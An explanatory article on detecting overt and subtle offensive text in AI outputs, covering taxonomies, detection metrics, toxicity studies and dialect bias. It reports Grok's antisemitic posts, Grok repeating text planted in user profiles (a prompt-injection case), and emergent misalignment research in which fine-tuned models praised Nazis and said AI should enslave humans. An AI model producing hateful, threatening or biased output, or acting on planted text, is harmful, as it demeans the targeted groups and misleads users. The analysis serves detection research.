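# Detecting overt and subtle offensive content in the outputs of generative AI

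## What makes an offensive output overt or subtle

Offensive language detection is the task of deciding, usually with software, whether a text insults, demeans or threatens people. Much of the research concerns people's social media posts. Generative AI, software that creates new text or images on request, has widened the task because chatbots and automated accounts also produce text that people find insulting. The insult can be overt, meaning it is plain from the wording, or subtle, meaning the reader has to infer it.

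A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (2024), Tony Veale, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, describes this as a path through a space of possible texts that starts at the prompt, moves with each choice of word, and ends at the finished text. No step in this process evaluates the sentence as a whole unless a developer adds such a check. A chatbot shows its output to the person who asked for it, while a social-media bot, a program with its own account, posts text where strangers will see it, often before any human has read it. The bot's text may come from a language model or from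 something as simple as a template with slots.

### Offence, toxicity and hate speech

Offence is the broadest of these notions, and it depends as much on the people involved as on the words. *An integrated explicit and implicit offensive language taxonomy*, by Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Bączkowska and colleagues, makes offensive language the top category, with 17 subcategories. Many detectors score toxicity, a label that covers rude, abusive and hateful text.

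Hate speech is a much narrower category than toxicity. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) adopts Meta's definition of hate speech as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, over a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, disability or sex. By this definition, a chatbot that calls a user a useless idiot has produced toxic text but not hate speech. If it politely argues that nobody should trust a religious minority, that is hate speech, though a toxicity detector may well give it a low score.

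Datasets blur these borders by defining their terms differently. *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares the definitions in several datasets. One ties abusive language to profanity, while another uses "offensive" for the overall rudeness, disrespect or toxicity of a post. Detectors trained on such different datasets learn different concepts, even if their scores have the same name.

### Where the line runs

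Readers can recognise overt, or explicit, offence from the words themselves, such as a slur, a threat or open abuse. They must infer subtle, or implicit, offence because no single word conveys it. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives mild examples of both. "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, while "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" is implicit because it suggests inferiority without stating it. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) drew an early version of this distinction in *Understanding Abuse*, where they sorted abuse by whether it has a specific target and how explicit it is. One of their implicit examples opens with "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today", which could be a compliment or a taunt depending on who says it to whom.

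"Recognisable from the words" is hard to turn into a rule, and researchers often settle for a keyword test. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) ties explicitness to the presence of slurs or profanities, and keeps a separate class for harmless texts that happen to contain one. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, likewise define implicit abuse as abuse that does not rest on unambiguously abusive words. But "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" contains no slur or swear word, so a strict keyword test would classify it as implicit abuse, though nobody has to infer anything. The result also depends on which words are in the list. Wiegand and colleagues read 2,500 abusive posts in which their lexicon of abusive words had found no match, and 14.5% of them were explicit but used words the lexicon lacked. *What Is This Book About?*, the introduction to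 a Cambridge volume on offensive language online, treats explicitness as a continuum, which seems right, and keyword tests divide that continuum at a convenient point.

An insult can be figurative and still be overt. "You talk like an idiot" is a simile, but the insult is obvious. Veale repeats two other examples from *Somewhere along your pedigree, a bitch got over the wall!* (Despot, Ostroški Anić and Veale, 2023). The first, the coarse expression that someone is "full of" excrement, is a metaphor and also an obvious insult. The second expresses concern for the person's life if they ever have an enema, and it is subtle because it takes the metaphor literally.

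Plainly worded sentences can also imply something offensive. In *Beyond Negative Stereotypes*, Lommel, Eder and colleagues (2025) collected sentences about women, Jews, Muslims, gay people and Black people that contain no negative wording. One example is "Women love talking about their feelings", which they read as implying that women are overly emotional. In a sample of 200 stereotypes from an existing benchmark, almost 40% were not negative in tone. A detector that looks for hostile sentiment would miss these.

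Subtle offensive content can still be severe. Piskorska argues in *On the strength of explicit and implicit verbal offences* that the target may find an implied offence stronger than a stated one, and Ocampo and colleagues hold that subtle abuse does at least as much harm as overt abuse.

### The remark about *Hamlet*

A Twitter bot that recommended books once posted that it "only became as emotional as a woman" after reading *Hamlet*. Veale, who reports the case, calls the wording so banal that no conceivable blocklist would catch it, but the premise profoundly sexist. The offence depends on readers inferring that premise from the words.

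*Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem* (2022) offers a way to set out the reasoning that connects a subtle remark to its offensive meaning. The researchers asked people to write an implicitly offensive remark, the blunt statement behind it, and each step of reasoning between the two. In one example, someone says that they like horseback riding and hears the reply "Oh, they are so strong!" The listener may reason that the horses need to be strong, then that they need strength because the rider is heavy, and conclude that the remark means "You are very fat."

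The offense in the *Hamlet* remark also depends on a chain of inferences. A phrase of the form "as X as a Y" presents Y as a standard case of X, so the reader has to accept women in general as the standard case of being emotional. The reader also has to take "emotional" in its unkind sense, irrational, rather than its kind one, easily moved. Veale interprets "woman" here as calling up the wailing banshee of old films and older jokes. "Only became" adds that the speaker was not emotional until a tragedy brought it on, which makes being emotional sound like a lapse. These inferences lead to something like "women are irrational". A reader who stops at the kind sense sees a tribute to Shakespeare instead, and neither Twitter nor its users objected to the post.

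Lommel and colleagues measured how much generalisation contributes to offence by putting the same claims into different frames and asking five members of the group in question to judge each sentence. The judges found 66% of the sentences abusive when they began with "all" ("All Jews are successful"), but only 6% when they began with "some". Swapping the group changed the verdict in 44% of cases. For example, a sentence that placed Jews in finance was judged abusive, but the same sentence about women was not. The *Hamlet* remark contains no "all", but its simile needs a claim about women at large to make sense. It also relies on an existing stereotype about women, so "as emotional as an accountant" would merely be odd.

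Whether an offensive output is overt or subtle has to be judged from the text and the inferences its readers are likely to draw, and human judges often disagree about those. The speaker's intention does not settle the question. The book bot, for example, had no opinion of women to uncover. Elder et al. (2025) point out that the recipients of a joke have no access to the speaker's private intentions, so a speaker can always claim to have been joking.

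### Typologies of implicit offence

Despot and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of detection to the concepts researchers use, and they find existing definitions of explicit and implicit offence inadequate. They describe implicitly offensive language as subtle, context-dependent and plausibly deniable. From a close qualitative reading of an implicitly offensive dataset, they developed a new typology and an operational definition for deciding whether a text qualifies. They also analysed the role of humour and figurative language in each type.

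Despot and colleagues mainly criticize earlier datasets because annotators mixed up content and form. Content is what a text conveys about its target, such as the claim that women are irrational, and form is the device that conveys it, such as a simile, a joke or a rhetorical question. They also object that researchers treat metaphor as the chief device of implicitness and overlook how often it is used in explicit insults. And they think the field relies too heavily on datasets restricted to one form, such as offensive comparisons, which cannot reflect the whole range of forms.

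Wiegand and colleagues' list of subtypes is a good test of the complaint. They sorted by hand 500 seemingly implicit posts from each of five English datasets. The shares in the table are theirs. The middle column, added here, applies the distinction between content and form to their labels.

| Subtype | What the label describes | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator (a group portrayed as wrongdoers) | content | 15.0% |
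| Other stereotype | content | 12.4% |
| Joke | form | 8.7% |
| Call for action against the target | content | 2.8% |
| Dehumanisation | content | 1.9% |
| Euphemistic construction | form | 1.8% |
| Rhetorical question | form | 1.4% |
| Comparison | form | 0.4% |
| Sarcasm | form | 0.4% |
| Other abuse that requires world knowledge | neither | 16.8% |
| Unknown | neither | 23.9% |
| Explicit after all | neither | 14.5% |

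The shares add up to 100%, so each post received a single label. But the *Hamlet* remark is a stereotype and a comparison, and arguably a joke as well. Annotators must choose one label for a post like this, so the training data for a classifier will have comparisons under three different labels. This may partly explain why the share for comparisons is so small.

Wiegand and colleagues divide the problem into categories so that different methods can handle different parts of it. Portrayals of a group as perpetrators use a fairly stable set of verbs for crimes and misdeeds, which a program could learn. Recognising jokes and sarcasm requires knowledge of the world and several steps of inference. The categories overlap, but they are still useful to someone building a detector because they help predict which method might work. They are much weaker as labels for training data, and on that point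 Despot and colleagues are more convincing.

Other schemes classify implicit content differently. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate speech by its coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution, but their categories include both content (such as inferiority language) and form (such as irony). *Cracking the Code* (2025) classifies by form alone, with types such as abbreviation and metaphor. Ocampo and colleagues let one message have several of 18 properties, so they don't have to choose a single category for it. Of their implicit messages, 59% require inference and 22% involve irony, and the properties often overlap. They also distinguish "implicit" from "subtle", which Veale and many others use interchangeably. Ocampo and colleagues call a message subtle if its phrasing is elusive, so a slur in a long, learned-sounding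 sentence is both explicit and subtle.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, partly by how much knowledge a detector needs. Simple classifiers can handle cases where the hidden meaning has become public knowledge. This implies that a coded phrase loses its subtlety once enough people know what it stands for, and then works much like an ordinary insult.

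### Where the subtlety comes from

Some subtle offence is deliberate. A user who knows that a platform blocks certain words can look for wording that conveys the same message without triggering the filter, and can get a chatbot to produce it. *SoftHateBench* (2026), a collection of generated test cases, focuses on this kind of polished hostility, which complies with the letter of platform policies. Readers with the right background can decode the hidden meaning from the text.

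Emergent offence arises when harmless parts combine into a hurtful whole, whether or not anyone intended it. The *Hamlet* remark is an example, since "emotional", "woman" and "Hamlet" are all innocent words. The bot took the comparison from similes it had harvested from the internet, as Veale explains, and attached it to a book recommendation without understanding the result. The remark shows none of the usual signs of disguise, such as odd spellings or known code words, but the sentence as a whole still contains the evidence of offence.

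In other cases the words are harmless in every combination, and the hurt comes from how they are used. Veale gives the example of a bot that sent plot details of films to people who were likely to see them. The details were true and politely worded, and were spoilers only because of who received them and when. A detector that receives only the text cannot catch this, however well it understands language.

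### Inner and outer regulation

Veale distinguishes two ways a developer can guard against offence. Inner regulation builds limits into the generator so that it never produces some outputs, or is unlikely to. A developer might keep ugly material out of the training data, or use human feedback to make offensive continuations improbable, though the model could still produce them in principle. Outer regulation leaves the generator unrestricted and checks each finished output before publication. Most systems combine the two, and Veale adds that people do as well, avoiding some ideas altogether and discarding others after thinking them through.

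Inner regulation is not enough to prevent emergent offence, because a generator limited to inoffensive words can still arrange them into the *Hamlet* remark. A person or program must also check the finished sentence.

Tools for detecting offensive content come in a few main kinds. A word list, or blocklist, contains forbidden words or strings that software searches for in each output. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled texts to score how likely a text is to be toxic. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an output breaks a written safety policy.

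### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs, and careful readers judge 100 of them offensive, 60 overtly and 40 subtly. A toxicity classifier gives every output a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets the threshold at 0.8, so the system flags every output that scores 0.8 or higher. It flags 80 outputs: 54 of the overt ones, 6 of the subtle ones and 20 harmless ones.

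Recall is the share of offensive outputs that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are offensive, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags, here 20 out of 900, or about 2.2%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the system might flag 57 overt, 18 subtle and 75 harmless outputs. Recall would then rise to 75%, precision would fall to 50%, and the false positive rate would increase to 8.3%.

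At the original threshold, the 60% recall combines 90% recall on overt offence with 15% on subtle offence, so it depends heavily on the mix of the two in the test set. Wiegand and colleagues checked eight English datasets and found that between 33% and 77% of the abusive posts in each contained an abusive word from their lexicon. If those shares matched the true proportions of overt offence, the same imaginary classifier would have a recall of about 40% on the dataset with the lowest share and 73% on the one with the highest.

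## How openly offensive outputs arise

Overtly offensive outputs can come from a model's original training text, the people who talk to it, the instructions its operator gives it, material it reads while answering, or later training on an unrelated task. Several of these causes can combine, as they did when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025.

### Training text

A language model learns to predict the next word mostly from web pages, and some of those pages are abusive. If an unfinished sentence resembles sentences from those pages that ended in an insult, the model assigns the insult a noticeable probability. Because the model's output is sampled at random from these probabilities, it will sometimes include the insult.

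Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model completed every prompt 25 times, generating up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1.

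They summarised the scores with two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Suppose a researcher tests a model on four prompts, with five continuations each instead of 25:

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest score |
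|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.30, 0.55, 0.10, 0.88, 0.40 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.15, 0.09, 0.58, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.58 |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the last column, (0.62 + 0.12 + 0.88 + 0.58) / 4 = 0.55. Three of the four prompts have a continuation at or above 0.5, so the toxicity probability is 75%, but only 4 of the 20 continuations, or 20%, reached 0.5. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of continuations per prompt, because each extra continuation is another chance of a high score. They therefore describe the risk to an operator who runs a model many times, rather than the risk to a user who receives one reply.

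The results for three generations of OpenAI's models were as follows. A prompt counts as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more itself.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
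| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |

GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-1 and did only slightly better, so size alone did not fix the problem. The 50% is the chance that at least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt was toxic, not the share of all its continuations that were toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)^25 is about 0.5. Real prompts differ in risk, so the average rate is somewhat higher.

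Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from each of the five unmodified models they tested. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but others looked harmless. The harmless-looking ones tended to end in an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", and the models completed the phrase in its coarse form.

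Gehman and colleagues also looked for the source of the toxicity. In the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. Stronger evidence came from training GPT-2 further on selected documents. Its toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% after extra training on non-toxic text, and rose to 77% after extra training on toxic text. Blocking GPT-2 from generating any word on a list of profanities and slurs lowered the probability only from 48% to 43%.

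All these numbers depend on Perspective, which relies heavily on swear words and slurs. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs, they agreed with Perspective on 80%. That is tolerable for measuring overt offence, but Perspective would probably have rated the *Hamlet* remark as clean.

### What fine-tuning changed

The models of 2020 only continued text. A chatbot also goes through fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples that teaches it to answer requests and avoid abuse. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open models with toxic and non-toxic prompts. For two of these, they had both the base version, which only continues text, and the fine-tuned "Instruct" version.

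| Model | Toxicity figure, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity figure, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

It is unclear exactly what these percentages count. Zhang and colleagues call them "toxicity probability" but define them as an average score, which can't be right because the base Llama model has 98.8% alongside a maximum score of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The rows can be compared with one another, but not with the figures from 2020. The models are also small and date from 2022 to 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how often current chatbots produce offensive outputs.

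Fine-tuning cut the figure for non-toxic prompts by a factor of roughly five to eight, but for toxic prompts it fell by only a third for Llama and a fifth for Mistral. Zhang and colleagues read some of the most toxic outputs by hand and found that they usually contained the same kind of toxicity as the prompt, such as profanity or insults. In one example, the model completed an insult that the prompt had begun and then declined to engage with that kind of language.

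### Users who supply the words

Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), users baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, in less than 24 hours. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised.

Users' words can reach a bot's posts in two ways. The bot may repeat a message on request, as Tay did for some users, in which case the offensive text appears in both the user's message and the output. The developer may also let the bot learn from its conversations, so that one user's words later appear in a reply to someone else. Learned abuse is harder to trace because the second conversation may have been polite until then.

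Strangers can also influence a chatbot that doesn't retrain on its conversations if it searches the web or reads a thread of posts before it answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that live access to the internet makes chatbots such as Tay and Grok riskier.

### Instructions and retrieved posts: Grok in July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot. It answers users publicly from its own account on X, the social network xAI owns. The model receives the user's request, other posts from the thread, and a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator).

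Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI also changed code that runs before the model. On Tuesday Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler. It also wrote "Every damn time, as they say" about a Jewish surname, and when users asked what that meant, it replied with antisemitic stereotypes. xAI noticed the posts that morning and removed the weekend's instruction during the day. The code change was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's text replies that afternoon.

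Michigan Public traced the behaviour to the weekend's instruction the next day, but xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed Monday's code change, which had accidentally restored discarded instructions. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour, a method called ablation, and identified three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect a post's tone and context in its reply, and the third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

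According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize an engaging reply over its "core values" and to reinforce whatever users had already written, including hate speech in the same thread. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but if the earlier posts in the thread were hateful, an instruction to match their tone was in effect an instruction to be hateful. Zhang and colleagues saw similar mirroring with toxic prompts, but here the operator's own instructions encouraged it.

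xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the post that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave several explanations that week, and they do not all fit this one. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. He also blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer reported, which is close to the company's version. But on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces that post, in which he promised a better foundation model, the underlying model on which xAI builds the chatbot.

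The company's claim is partly convincing, because the instructions probably triggered the outburst. It began after they were changed and ended when xAI took the system offline, and nobody has suggested that the model itself changed that night. But the instructions cannot have been the whole cause, because the stereotypes and the stock phrase about surnames had to come from somewhere else, which could have been the thread, the model's training text or both. The Decoder notes that some of the antisemitic replies appeared without clear prompting from users, which suggests that over-compliance is not a full explanation and that the model contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise judged that Grok's training and the material it draws on had both probably played a part. Researchers could test how much the model contributed by giving the same three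 lines and the same threads to a different model and counting the hateful replies.

Grok's instructions had already caused problems in May 2025, when it repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The problems continued after the repairs of July 2025. In March 2026 X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to a Sky News report relayed in Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026).

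### Text planted where a bot will read it

In August 2026, Grok posted a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation that he had committed a serious crime. Users had put the inflammatory text in their profiles and then prompted Grok to repeat it, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports. The text then appeared under Grok's name, in front of a much larger audience.

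When a user types an insult and asks a bot to repeat it, as happened with Tay, a check on incoming messages can find the insult. With a planted text, the request can look harmless, because the offensive words enter only when the system fetches the profile. To stop this at the input, an operator has to check everything the model reads, including biographies and web pages.

When asked about its posts, Grok attributed them to a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat only as information, so that the model follows them. The term may overstate what happened here. If a user asks for the contents of a profile and the bot posts them, it has followed an ordinary request without recognizing what it was repeating. Grok's explanation is also weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations the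 way it generates any other text and may have no information about what happened inside the system.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model produce offensive outputs, even when the training examples contain nothing offensive. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to human interests, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Some answers to the dinner-party question named leading Nazis and praised their ideas, and some answers to other questions said that AI should enslave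 humans.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore depended on the answers looking like sabotage of an unsuspecting user, not on the flawed code alone. One possible explanation is that the model could fit the original examples most easily by becoming more like a malicious character in general. Later work has linked the effect to features inside models that resemble such personas.

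Fine-tuning on bad advice can trigger misalignment, as fine-tuning on flawed code can. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. These rates cover every kind of misaligned answer, including dangerous advice in a friendly tone, so the share that was hateful or abusive must be smaller.

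"Emergent" here describes behaviour that appears although nobody trained the model for it. The word has a different sense when applied to the *Hamlet* remark, where the emergent offence lies in the remark's meaning. When a model trained on flawed code praises leading Nazis, the behaviour is emergent, but readers can recognise the offence at once.

### What an output filter would have caught

A check on finished outputs, Veale's outer regulation, works the same way however the text arose. *RealToxicityPrompts* used Perspective scores to label continuations as toxic, so a filter that uses Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 would, by construction, flag every continuation the study counted as toxic. It would miss only those that the study also missed.

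A filter that reads whole sentences can easily catch the open racism and praise of Hitler that Tay and Grok produced. xAI evidently thought so too. While Grok's text replies were off, the company announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but The Decoder points out that it did not specify the measures.

That announcement came 13 months before the profile incident. The check may have failed in August 2026, or xAI may have dropped it by then, but it could also have worked as described and still let the posts through. A call to kill a named businessman is overtly offensive, but it is not hate speech because it does not attack him for a protected characteristic, so a filter needs a separate rule for threats. The false accusation is even harder to detect, since it can be worded as a calm statement of fact, and recognising it as a smear requires knowing that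 it is untrue.

Filtering the outputs of the fine-tuned models is similarly difficult. A filter could catch open admiration for Nazi leaders, but a guest list of their names contains no insult, and the same names may be appropriate in a history chatbot's answers. Blocking the worst answers would also leave the model unchanged, and its friendly but dangerous advice would need a different check.

Grok's remark about the surname would have been the most likely of the July posts to get past a filter. "Every damn time" contains one mild swear word and is a common complaint. To catch the remark, a filter would have to account for the surname, the fact that it is often Jewish, and the way antisemites use the phrase. Grok posted the stereotypes that made the meaning plain only in later replies, after users had asked it to explain.

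## How subtly offensive outputs arise

An output can be subtly offensive because a program has combined harmless pieces of text, because a language model has learned a stereotype, or because a user has asked for a disguised insult. The first cause is easiest to see in simple bots, because anyone can follow every step they take.

### Swapped headlines

@twoheadlines, a Twitter bot built by the programmer Darius Kazemi, replaced the subject of one news headline with the subject of another. An example from Veale starts with "Yoona looked stunning in her red carpet dress", an ordinary compliment to a South Korean singer. The bot replaces "Yoona" with "Bruce Willis" from a second headline and leaves every other word unchanged. The result, "Bruce Willis looked stunning in her red carpet dress", is a joke about a man in a dress. Kazemi (2015), in *Transphobic joke detection*, objects that this common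 trope only denigrates people who don't deserve it. He estimated that about 1 in 200 of the bot's jokes were of this kind.

Both headlines were respectable and came from newspapers, but replacing Yoona's name while keeping "her" and "dress" created an offensive mismatch. Mismatches also produced the bot's best jokes, such as a headline in which a politician "opens up to third-party developers", which suggests that developers can pay for access. Kazemi could not ban all mismatches without ending the bot, so he banned one type of swap.

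His code looks up the first word of each subject in data on American and British first names. If one is clearly male and the other clearly female, the bot discards the joke. This stops headlines like the Bruce Willis one, but also every other swap between a man and a woman, even in a headline about a budget. It once blocked a swap between "Star Wars" and "Sean Combs" because Star is a woman's name. Kazemi was willing to lose ten possibly good jokes to stop one bad one. At that rate, the filter's precision would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. A joke bot can always make another joke, but a chatbot that withheld ten good answers for every bad one would soon lose its users.

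The filter also lets a joke through if either name is missing from its data, and a list of American and British names may well lack "Yoona". Veale classes the filter as outer regulation, although the code compares only the two names and does not check the finished headline. The filter works only because this bot has a single way of producing this kind of joke, and Kazemi did not consider it a general solution.

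A general detector would need information that Bruce Willis is a man, and would have to link "her" to him and identify the trope. First names are a poor guide to the right pronoun for transgender and non-binary people. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MisgenderMender*, point out that research on toxicity detection does not address misgendering, which means referring to someone as the wrong gender. They collected texts about 30 people whose gender differs from the one recorded at birth. Language models wrote 1,032 of the texts, and *MisgenderMender* lists 263 of these, about a quarter, as misgendering the person. To detect misgendering, a system uses a profile of each person's gender identity, pronouns and any former name, because the wording alone does not show whether a pronoun such as "she" is correct or insulting.

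### A simile from the web

@ReadMeLikeABot, the bot that made the *Hamlet* remark, replied to anyone who used the hashtag #ReadMeLikeABook. Each reply filled a template with a theme, a simile and a book. The similes came from web pages that contained the pattern "about as X as Y", which people tend to use for playful exaggeration, as in "about as useful as a chocolate teapot". The similes therefore included many jokes, some of which reflected their writers' prejudices.

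The bot's own word list blocked one draft, a recommendation of *To Kill a Mockingbird* with a simile that named a sexual crime. But the bot posted another reply that compared the speaker's former charm to "a photo album of the Holocaust". The *Hamlet* line also passed, because a list that blocked "woman" or "emotional" would have blocked many harmless recommendations.

The phrase "as emotional as a woman" in the *Hamlet* remark expressed a stereotype before the bot found it, whereas the newspaper sentences behind the red carpet headline were inoffensive until @twoheadlines combined them. The bot behind the *Hamlet* remark put the phrase into a polite recommendation, where readers had less reason to expect an insult. Nobody intended that result, whatever the simile's original author meant. To catch it, a detector must recognise the stereotype and infer that the simile depends on it. ChatGPT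 did this when Veale asked it about the line.

### Stereotypes absorbed from training text

A language model's training text contains many prejudices, which affect the probabilities the model assigns to words. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) measured this effect for African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. The study adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

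The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Without mentioning race, they inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety, where topics differ as in real life, and the results were largely the same. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

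To score an adjective, the researchers compared its probability after the two versions of a tweet. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version and 0.001 after the standard English one. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.002 / 0.001), or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that the dialect made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the adjective was more likely after the standard English version. Averaging the scores over many tweets reduces the influence of any single tweet.

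The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" as the adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with African American English. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have surveyed Americans about their stereotypes of African Americans several times since 1933. The tested models' hidden associations were closest to the 1933 answers and even less favourable, whereas their open ones most resembled the 2012 answers.

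The associations also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

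Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether training on human feedback, which teaches chatbots to give answers people approve of, removes the prejudice. They compared GPT-3, which lacks this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which has it. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
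| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, open stereotypes became much more favourable, while the small change in hidden ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to what developers look for. Web text contains both open racism and mocking imitations of African American English. Developers filter out and train against open racism, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English alike. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are only one pair of models and may differ in other ways. Larger models processed African American English better and showed less open prejudice, but more hidden prejudice.

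Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models simply rated people lower for bad spelling. They tried artificially garbled text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and neither accounted for the result.

### Retests on newer models

Later experiments mostly confirm the hidden bias but complicate the claim that models behave well when a prompt names the group. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet on its own, they rated the standard version better on nearly every trait, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the gap generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. The larger gap matters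 when a model compares people directly, as in ranking job applicants.

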